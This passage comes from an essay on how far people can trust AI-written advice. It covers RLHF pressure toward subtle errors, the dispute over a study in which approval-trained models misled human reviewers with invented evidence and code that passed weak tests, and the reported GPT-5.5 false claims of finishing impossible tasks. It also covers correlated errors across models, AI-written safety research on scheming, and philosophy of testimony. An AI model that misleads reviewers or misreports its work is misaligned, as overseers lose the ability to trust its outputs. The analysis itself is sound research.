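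Krügel and his co-authors suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant to think about, so people seize on any advice that lets them escape it and find reasons for following it afterwards. Participants' later ratings fit this account. Among those who followed reasoned advice, people who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31 out of 6) than people who read the same words from a moral advisor (3.79), even though they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority.

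Every group in the experiment received advice, so it can't measure how far each recommendation moved people from the view they would have reached alone. It also used a single, famously artificial dilemma. But one plain sentence was enough to influence people, which is evidence that the quality of a model's prose doesn't explain all of its influence.

### The same financial advice in three styles

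A result from August 2026 seems to point the other way, but it compares styles of writing. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) presented the same facts, figures and recommendations for each scenario in three styles. The AI style was impersonal and full of conditional analysis, the Expert style was measured and built around principles of financial planning, and the third imitated an informal post on an online forum. The 285 US adults in the study rated the Expert style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice.

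The gaps between Expert and AI style were small to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, and appeared even when the advice carried no label. The largest gap was for readability, which fits the idea that people favour what is easy to read. Participants also thought the source of the Expert-style advice knew more about finance, although both versions contained the same information.

Labels had a more limited effect. Correct labels changed little, but AI-style advice falsely labeled as the work of a human expert or a forum scored 0.42 standard deviations higher for overall quality than the same advice with no label. The researchers suggest that people may examine advice more closely when they think it comes from an AI. Since anyone can ask a model to write like a financial planner, the lower ratings apply to one writing style, not to AI advice in general.

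### Why training for approval can hide errors

People in these experiments reacted to preselected answers. When a model is trained on human feedback, people's reactions also help determine what it writes later. An answer that reviewers approve of earns the same reward whether it is correct or contains a mistake they missed.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers accept 10% of the obvious mistakes and 80% of the subtle ones, so they approve 8 obvious mistakes and 16 subtle ones. Subtle mistakes were a fifth of the total, but they are two thirds of the mistakes that earned a reward. If the model's later mistakes occur in those new proportions, reviewers will accept about 57% of them, up from 24%. After another round, they will accept about 76%. The acceptance rate rises even though the reviewers are as careful as before, and it can rise without any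 intention to deceive them.

Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. They expect it to skew the errors in AI-written alignment research towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The worry applies to tasks where approval is a poor guide to correctness. Where reviewers judge well, the same pressure removes mistakes, and even in the example above, training would make obvious mistakes rarer.

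Reviewers also know from experience what human mistakes look like, but a model's mistakes may look different. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test to see whether another model is scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. The invented medical references are a real example of a similar problem. A doctor who cites a detailed but non-existent trial has probably committed fraud, which colleagues rarely have to consider, but a model can produce such a reference in the course of an ordinary answer.

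AI agents can also write far more than people can read carefully, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current models' work are still fairly easy to catch. But they note that models behave worse on harder tasks, and cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

### The dispute over whether feedback trains models to mislead

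Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real reviewers. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

The researchers then trained the models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, which stand in for human raters. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from different models. A program earned its reward by passing two simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

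Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
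|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct, but reviewers approved more of them. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first story reward and by 18.3 points on the programs. Reviewers used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort.

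Wen and colleagues looked at why people missed the errors. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer about a story often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued more consistently and invented better evidence, including convincing statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on tests, and the programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote. In one example, the reviewer accepted the trained model's program but not the original model's, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

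Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of imitated approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward. The researchers concluded that ordinary feedback training can teach a model to mislead even when nobody intends it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the word "ordinary". They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed that the models they trained to answer questions about stories each gave one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then read the code and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) during training, though the stories averaged about 5,000. The remaining text usually didn't contain enough information to answer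 the question. The reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, because it hasn't seen the relevant part of the story. Its reward can't depend on whether a quotation is real, because the reward model has nothing to check the quotation against. Training can therefore improve little except how the argument sounds. Chandna and colleagues regard these features as major bugs that make misleading answers far more likely.

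They reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model that could take in more text. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human reviews, and they retested only one of the three settings. They also put the missing-story problems back while keeping the newer model and its written reasoning. Accuracy was considerably lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the choice of model or prompt must have contributed. On the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be somewhat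 surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training tools commonly cut off long texts and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers with too little time to check a long document. They said that intention is a matter of degree and maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

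The reply is stronger on the reward model than on the cut stories. Many people who judge a model's answer, such as the board reading about Northside, see only the argument. A reward model without the story is a fair imitation of them, though the paper should have said this was by design. Hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer is harder to defend, because it leaves that model no option of being right, which a developer would normally want to fix.

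Part of the original finding still holds. The reviewers' mistakes were real, and they show that training against a poor reward can produce wrong answers that attentive people accept more often. The programming result is weaker than it looked, but nobody has overturned it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points come from one flawed setup with small models, so they are no longer a trustworthy estimate of how large the effect is when developers train a model competently on ratings from paid reviewers.

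### What approval is worth

A rise in false approvals matters to a reader because it changes how much an approval is worth. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are true, $a$ the share of true answers that reviewers approve, and $b$ the share of false answers that they approve. Then the share of approved answers that are true is

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

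Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true, and reviewers approve 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 54 true ones and 12 false ones. The approval rate is 66%, and about 82% of the approved answers are true.

Now suppose that training leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 54% of them. That 24-point rise is about as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured on the stories. Reviewers still approve 54 true answers, but they now approve about 22 false ones. The approval rate rises from 66% to 76%, while the share of approved answers that are true falls to 71%. A developer who tracks approval would record an improvement, although people relying on approved answers would be wrong more often.

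Training may also make a model more accurate, as it did in the repaired experiment, and this can outweigh the harm from more false approvals. With false approvals at 54%, the model would have to be right about 73% of the time, up from 60%, for an approved answer to be as trustworthy as it was at the start. If it were right 80% of the time, about 87% of approved answers would be true, and readers would be better off even though each remaining mistake was harder to catch.

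The developer can't tell from the approval rate alone which of these has happened. The rate would also rise to 76% if reviewers stayed as hard to fool as before and the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 76%. About 90% of approved answers would then be true, instead of 71%. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs some questions whose answers are known independently of the reviewers.

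## When coherence and agreement are evidence of truth

Suppose the hospital board puts its question to four more language models, and all five answer that merging the emergency departments will save money. How much the board learns from the extra four depends on how the models came to agree. Philosophers worked out most of the mathematics for this while arguing about the more general question of whether beliefs can support one another without outside help.

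### Stories with no contact with the world

Most of your reasons for a belief are other beliefs, which need reasons of their own. Foundationalists think this chain ends in beliefs that don't depend on others, such as beliefs about what you can see in front of you. Coherentists think a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes Laurence BonJour's 1985 version, in which justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and individual beliefs get it from their place in the system.

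Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* quotes an everyday example of such a fit. You remember a commotion in the night, a smell of skunk, and a lid that was on the bin when you went to bed. This morning the bin is on its side and rubbish is strewn around it. Each of these makes the others more probable, and together they suggest that a skunk came by.

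One objection to treating coherence as evidence of truth is that a good novel is coherent too. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. A related objection is that for any coherent system, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. This is easy to demonstrate with a language model. A board member could ask for the case for closing Northside, then for the case against, and receive two reports that are each free of contradictions.

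Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as the belief that the bin is overturned. That leaves open how much credibility these beliefs need before coherence can add to it.

### Two conditions on agreement

C. I. Lewis gave the example in 1946 of witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. There are a vast number of false stories they could have told, so their agreement would be very surprising unless the story were true. Lewis thought their agreement was evidence only if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with, while BonJour thought independence was enough.

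Let $A$ be the claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the facts that two sources each report it. The sources are *conditionally independent* if, once you know whether $A$ is true, hearing one report tells you nothing about whether the other source will report the same:

$$P(E_2\mid E_1, A)=P(E_2\mid A),\qquad P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)=P(E_2\mid \neg A)$$

Bayes's theorem then gives the odds on $A$ after both reports:

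$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid\neg A)}$$

A source has no credibility of its own if its report alone leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged. Its fraction, the probability of the report if $A$ is true divided by its probability if $A$ is false, is then exactly 1, so multiplying the odds by any number of such fractions leaves them unchanged. If every fraction is greater than 1, each further report raises the odds. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson both published proofs of this kind, which support Lewis against BonJour.

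Suppose the board gives the merger a 0.3 chance of saving money. Each model would predict savings with probability 0.8 if the merger will save money and 0.4 if it won't, so one prediction of savings doubles the odds that it will.

| How the five agreeing reports came about | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 0.93 |
| Five copies of one report | 0.46 |
| An even chance that all five share one source | 0.54 |
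| Sources with no credibility of their own | 0.30 |

The third case is the most realistic for the board, which doesn't know how the models are related. Its result of 0.54 is much closer to the figure for copies than to the one for independent sources, because the agreement is also evidence of copying. Even if the claim were true, five independent models would all report savings only about 33% of the time. After five identical answers, the board should therefore raise its estimate that the models share a source from 50% to 83%. Ten identical answers would lower the probability of the claim further, to 0.49.

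Reports don't have to be fully independent for their agreement to be evidence of truth. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer notes that his earlier argument against coherentism depended on conditional independence. He now prefers a weaker condition: given the first report, the second must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Goldman applied the same test to a second expert's agreement.

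Roche thinks BonJour and Lewis may have meant different things by "no credibility". Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Truth-tellers always name the culprit, and liars pick one of the nine innocent people at random. Half of these witnesses would name Smith if he were guilty, but only one in eighteen would if he were innocent. One accusation therefore raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. On Roche's reading, BonJour would say the first witness had no credibility because the probability of guilt was only 50% after the accusation, while Lewis would say the witness had plenty because the accusation had raised it from 10%. To have no credibility in Lewis's sense, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth, and the probability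 of Smith's guilt would stay at 10% even if twenty such witnesses accused him.

Roche concludes that the proofs don't refute coherentism. Coherentists can accept that a person's beliefs tend to be true and deny only that this tendency justifies a belief by itself. Even if this is a good defence of the theory, the board still has to find out whether the models have any credibility on hospital mergers, because their agreement can't give them any.

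### Why no coherence score can rank reports by truth

Even when both conditions hold, it isn't straightforward whether the more coherent of two reports is always the more probable, other things being equal. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until somebody adds "Tweety is a penguin". The three statements are more coherent than the first two, but the three together can't be more probable than the first two alone. If the third statement comes from another witness, however, that report is new evidence, and the three together may then be more probable than the first two were before it. A model that elaborates on its own answer can add a detail that makes the answer more coherent, but it doesn't add another witness's report.

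Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that the general hope fails even with independent and partly reliable witnesses. They consider $n$ statements, each from a different source, where every source has the same reliability $r$, from 0 for a worthless source to 1 for a perfect one. If $a_i$ is the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly $i$ of the statements are false, the probability that all of them are true after the reports is

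$$\frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} a_i(1-r)^i}$$

They then compare two sets of three statements that are equally likely at the outset to be entirely true.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if $r=0.5$ | All true, if $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Set 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Very reliable sources hardly ever make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single mistake, which is likelier in Set 1. Less reliable sources make two mistakes fairly often, and that is likelier in Set 2. Which set is more probable therefore depends on how reliable the sources are. A coherence score calculated only from the probabilities of the statements must rank the sets the same way in both columns (or as tied in both), so it will be wrong in at least one of them. Bovens and Hartmann think we should give up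 the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

Olsson's theorem, from his 2005 book *Against Coherence*, applies even when just two witnesses say the same thing. He shows that any coherence measure that distinguishes between such cases will sometimes give the higher score to the case where the witnesses' claim is less likely to be true. In a simplified example, two witnesses name Smith, and each either saw the crime or picked a suspect at random. Their agreement is more striking with ten suspects than with two. If each witness had a 50% chance of having seen the crime, the probability that Smith is guilty is 93% with ten suspects and 90% with two. If the chance was only 10%, the probabilities are 33% and 60%. Smith is more likely to be guilty in the case with the more striking agreement only if the witnesses are fairly reliable.

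In reply, Meijs and Douven, among others, question which things the theorems hold fixed when they compare two sets of statements. Schupbach proved that coherence does go with truth under some stricter conditions, though Schubert disputed whether those conditions were consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed would make coherence track truth by definition. Wheeler objects mainly to the independence assumption, and suggests asking whether coherence indicates that the sources are reliable instead of whether their statements are true. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, turns to a different account, on which coherence depends on how well statements explain each other.

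The theorems are also compatible with using coherence as a rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually went with higher probability on almost all of the established measures. But anyone who applies such a rule to an AI-written report still has to estimate how reliable the sources are, which is what they hoped to avoid.

### Asking one model many times

The easiest way to collect agreeing reports is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the answers can differ. In a method called *self-consistency*, developers sample several answers and keep the most common one. This filters out occasional errors but reinforces errors the model usually makes. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, the majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. But if it is right 40%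 of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time.

People also use the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on 265,000 LLM answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected, 50 for each question they ran. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness in every condition, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

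GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but among the least informative. It gave the same answer at least four times out of five on 77% of the science results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version was less consistent but about as accurate. Some of the agreement had little to do with science. When Ding shuffled the options, the smaller model kept the same answer across the different orders on only 35% of questions, and both models tended to avoid option D wherever it appeared.

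GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and these models mostly answered without reasoning first. Asking the smaller one to reason step by step cut its error rate on high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, on 48 of the science questions. It was highly consistent on 88% of them and got 36% of those wrong, though a few answer keys may be faulty. Agreement was more useful for saving money, since stopping once the answers converged took 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

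### Agreement between different models

Models from different companies are less independent than they look, because they learn from much of the same public text and developers train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore not become more independent as they become more accurate.

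Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 91% of them. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.99% of their unanimous answers. Unanimity was still good evidence, since a typical single model was right only about two thirds of the time.

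Other recent measurements are similar. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) estimates that seven models are equivalent to 2.58 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Such comparisons slightly overstate the advantage of a single model, because the researchers needed an answer key to identify the best one. The board has no answer key, so it can't choose a model this way. For Kohli's nine models, the vote (72.0%) did beat the average member (67.5%).

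At least one of the 15 models got the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but with few options, some model will often be right by luck, so this is weak evidence that a better voting rule could find the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds that all of them failed on some of the same open-ended questions, which almost never happened on multiple-choice versions. A vote can't select an answer that no model proposed, and questions such as what a hospital merger will do don't come with options.

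Choosing models from different families helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that two models accept the same false claim at a rate that depends on how often each is wrong as well as on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$\text{false agreement}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If these are 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if their errors overlap. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, false agreement rose slightly.

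*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models was unanimous but marked wrong on only six of 198 science problems, and judged only four of those to be real errors. In each of the four, the models had all relied on the same convention or heuristic, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole. A careful reader who knew only that convention would probably have made the same mistake.

Letting the models exchange messages can destroy what independence they have. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes networks of 32 interacting agents. Even when 24 of them started with the correct answer, the group settled on it in only 28% to 45% of runs. A board that saw only the final consensus would not know that most of the agents had started out right.

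### Contradictions are easier to interpret than consistency

Incoherence is more informative than coherence in one respect, because two contradictory statements can't both be true. Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find errors that models share, without needing an answer key. For example, they ask two models to judge the statement that 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, the statement that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error.

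The check misses errors when two models both accept the false statement in a pair and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. In one illustration, two models share errors on ten of 100 pairs of statements. They contradict themselves on six of those pairs, but their answers on the other four look like correct ones. Training a model to be consistent makes this worse, because it removes the contradictions but can leave the errors. In the worst case in the experiments, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the check could prove only that the error rate was at least 11%.

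### When consistency recovers the truth

Sometimes coherence does find correct answers that nobody supplied. *Internal coherence maximisation* is a training method that Wen and a different group of colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The developer gives a model a set of unlabelled examples, such as statements that might be true or false, and searches for the set of labels that the model finds easiest to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes out this *mutual predictability*, which amounts to

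$$\sum_{n}\log_2 P(\text{label}_n\mid\text{all the other labels})$$

where the model itself supplies the probabilities. A labelling scores well if the model, shown all the labels but one, would confidently fill in the one that's missing.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on guessing bloggers' gender from their writing, which models can do far better than people after pretraining alone. The researchers had the true answers, so they could check the results. Neither prompting with labels from weaker human judges nor ordinary commercial post-training made full use of the models' ability. For a task like this, human labels may be a worse guide than the model's own coherence.

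The same researchers also built a task on which the method should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and paired poems so that the one mentioning the sun always counted as better. The model's only instruction was to pick the better poem, and the method did no better than guessing. Coherence led the search to concepts the model already had, and the idea that good poems mention the sun wasn't among them.

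This fits Lewis's condition, because the method works when pretraining has already given each of the model's judgements some credibility, and coherence then combines them. The objection about alternative systems also applies here. If a model is asked which policies are just, the most predictable set of labels might be the one that follows a familiar political ideology throughout. The search would favour that set for its consistency, and unlike with the bloggers' genders, there is no answer key to show whether it was right.

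### Ten papers and one assumption

Shared errors matter most when someone has to draw one conclusion from a large body of AI-written work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI agent has written ten research papers, each giving some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk of scheming looks very small. But all ten may rely on the same theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten can fail, even though a reviewer could check each one and find no other fault.

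An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the odds that the system is scheming are even, and each paper has a 0.8 chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, whether or not the system is scheming, and that if it is wrong, a paper is just as likely to be reassuring about a scheming system as about a safe one. The same ten papers would then lower the probability only to about 9%, and a thousand more of the same kind would barely change it. A single study that tested the theory would be more informative than those additional thousand papers.

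In practice, unlike in this example, the people combining the evidence may not know about a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues trace such hidden links to three sources. The agents may share weights, data and training, the human reviewers may have the same biases, and the research may rely on common methods and concepts. The links can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at once. The developer could make the evidence easier to combine by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose those papers, the developer would also have to trust it to choose well.

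Human experts can also agree because they share a mistake, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. People who attend the same schools and read the same textbooks pick up the same blind spots. But they also have different careers and experiences, and some of them can build a reputation by proving the others wrong. Ten copies of one agent have the same weights, so a misconception in one is likely to be present in all ten. They can also write far more papers than human experts can, so the misconception can affect more work.

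The human version appears to be milder, though the available numbers are rough. On the sentence tasks where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, Kohli's figures for people were 4.0 to 5.8. However, he counted an answer as correct if most human annotators had chosen it, so a mistake that most people share would not have counted against them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when a surprising event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Spiro also found signs that the models had inherited human biases. Even before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to go wrong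 on the same kinds of question as the models, though he could compare only five categories. If that pattern is real, a board member whose hunch matches a model's answer has less confirmation than they might think.

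## Whether a language model can have the standing of an expert

A hospital board might treat a language model's advice on a merger as it would a human consultant's, giving it extra weight because of its source even without following all of the reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can qualify for that treatment. Some think it would have to understand the subject, and others think it only has to be more reliable than the people who depend on it.

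### Understanding or reliability

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions. They draw on virtue epistemology, which considers the intellectual abilities behind a belief as well as its truth. On their account, expertise requires a connection to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they don't display. According to a University of Zurich summary (IBME, *New Publication*), the argument covers language models, which can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

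Ferrario and his co-authors think that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own work, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. They rely on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. In their view, any duty to rely on the system's superior accuracy is a duty to rely on the pair.

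This fits a radiologist who knows which kinds of scan a system handles well and notices when an image is unusual. It fits the hospital board less well, because the board knows little about mergers. Combining the board with a model that doesn't understand mergers either wouldn't produce a hybrid that understands them.

Lange follows Rico Hauswald in defending a functional view, on which a source has authority if it is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, whether or not it has beliefs. Lange cites medical systems that make fewer false diagnoses than doctors and detect patterns no person could find. Critics object that AI systems have no beliefs and no intention to communicate. Lange replies that some AI systems already serve so clearly as authorities that we should reject any theory of authority that requires beliefs.

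That argument won't persuade someone who thinks these systems are more like very good thermometers. A thermometer measures your temperature better than your hand does, but few people would call it an authority. Goldman's example of the blindfolded speaker supports the functional view better, because a long run of correct descriptions is a good reason to believe the next one, even if the speaker understands nothing about cars.

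The two sides disagree partly about definitions. An expert in Goldman's sense has a large stock of true beliefs, so a system without beliefs can't be one. An authority in Jäger's sense has to be much better placed than you and able to help, a definition a machine could meet more easily. But understanding can matter to a listener even on the functional view. A consultant who knows why earlier mergers saved money might notice that a new one is different, while a source that has only picked up a pattern may keep applying it.

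### Between instruments and experts

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that shared opacity makes experts and AI systems the same kind of "black box", deserving the same blind trust from non-experts. She rejects a popular argument that compares trusting opaque AI with trusting a surgeon. According to that argument, patients trust surgeons without being able to follow their reasoning or inspect their brains, so opacity shouldn't rule out trusting AI either.

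An important difference between human experts and large AI systems is that there may be nobody who can explain how an AI system reached a particular answer. A patient may not understand a surgeon's decision, but other surgeons can question it, and they can stop the surgeon from practising.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the comparison, which is to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. AI doesn't have to be an expert for that, on their view. They also suggest that AI could be a new case in which the categories of scientific instrument and expert overlap. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that deep learning has features of both, but that scientists can't justify relying on it in quite the way they justify relying on instruments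 or experts.

People trust calculators and clocks because of how they are designed and calibrated, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes. They trust experts because experts have training and other experts can challenge them. A language model doesn't fit either pattern neatly. No engineer wrote the rules it uses to answer a question about mergers, and a user who questions the answer gets more text from the same model.

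Majszak and Sartori's reply leaves open what would make a particular system worth believing. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers an answer using AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had argued that science runs on trust between researchers, and that with an opaque system there is nobody to trust, because nobody understands everything it learned in training. *Of Opaque Oracles* responds that scientists can do without such a person as long as trustworthy researchers have collected strong empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the task. Researchers could get this evidence for AlphaFold2 by comparing its predictions with protein shapes determined by experiment.

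Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also disagrees with Koskinen. He argues that developers can take responsibility for what an opaque system does, and that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by humans, because any generalisation from evidence may be wrong.

Another objection, made by Mizrahi (2025) in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, is that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be accountable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) explains why this might matter. Scientists who depend on a colleague's understanding can question that colleague, contest the claim and impose consequences for bad work. An AI system has no reputation at stake. People can hold its developer to account, but the developer is responsible for a whole product and has probably never seen the claim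 about Northside.

AlphaFold2 is reliable even though, like a language model, it has no reputation to lose, so accountability can't be necessary for reliability. Accountability matters more where nobody can measure reliability. A consultant whose career would suffer from a careless report has a reason to check it, and a board that can't check the report itself can still count that incentive in the report's favour.

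### Whether a model can testify

People often believe something simply because an expert told them. Most philosophers think only persons can give such testimony. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions behind that view.

The most familiar condition on testimony is that the speaker must intend to testify. Jennifer Lackey's definition also covers a communication that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, but she holds that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. A car's navigation system announcing that a road is closed therefore would not count. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated can still reasonably believe the announcement.

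Philosophers assume that we can judge a testifier as rational and responsible. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives a false result, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not the computer. Philosophers also assume that testimony involves a kind of trust that only persons can receive. In Annette Baier's account, a machine can disappoint you but can't betray you as a person can. Someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who built and maintain it.

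These arguments may show that a model's answer isn't testimony in the ordinary sense, but not that you shouldn't believe it. Fricker's passenger has good reason to believe the announcement, because the railway knows where its trains are and wants passengers to know too.

Freiman proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*. An output counts as AI-testimony if it states something that could be true or false, if the technology generates and delivers it without another human directly involved, and if the recipient experiences it as similar to a human's words. This lets philosophers discuss what people learn from chatbots without crediting chatbots with human agency. But the conditions don't help anyone decide what to believe, since the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would also count as AI-testimony.

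Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, complains more broadly that revising concepts for AI does little to answer the important questions. He would reason about an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, as scientists use one system to model another, without claiming that it literally testifies. With this approach, the board could start with the questions it would ask a consultant and see which are still useful. "Who is paying you?" becomes a useful question about the developer. "Have you seen a merger like this before?" is less useful, because a model can write a convincing "yes" without any such experience.

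### Relying on a model as an object

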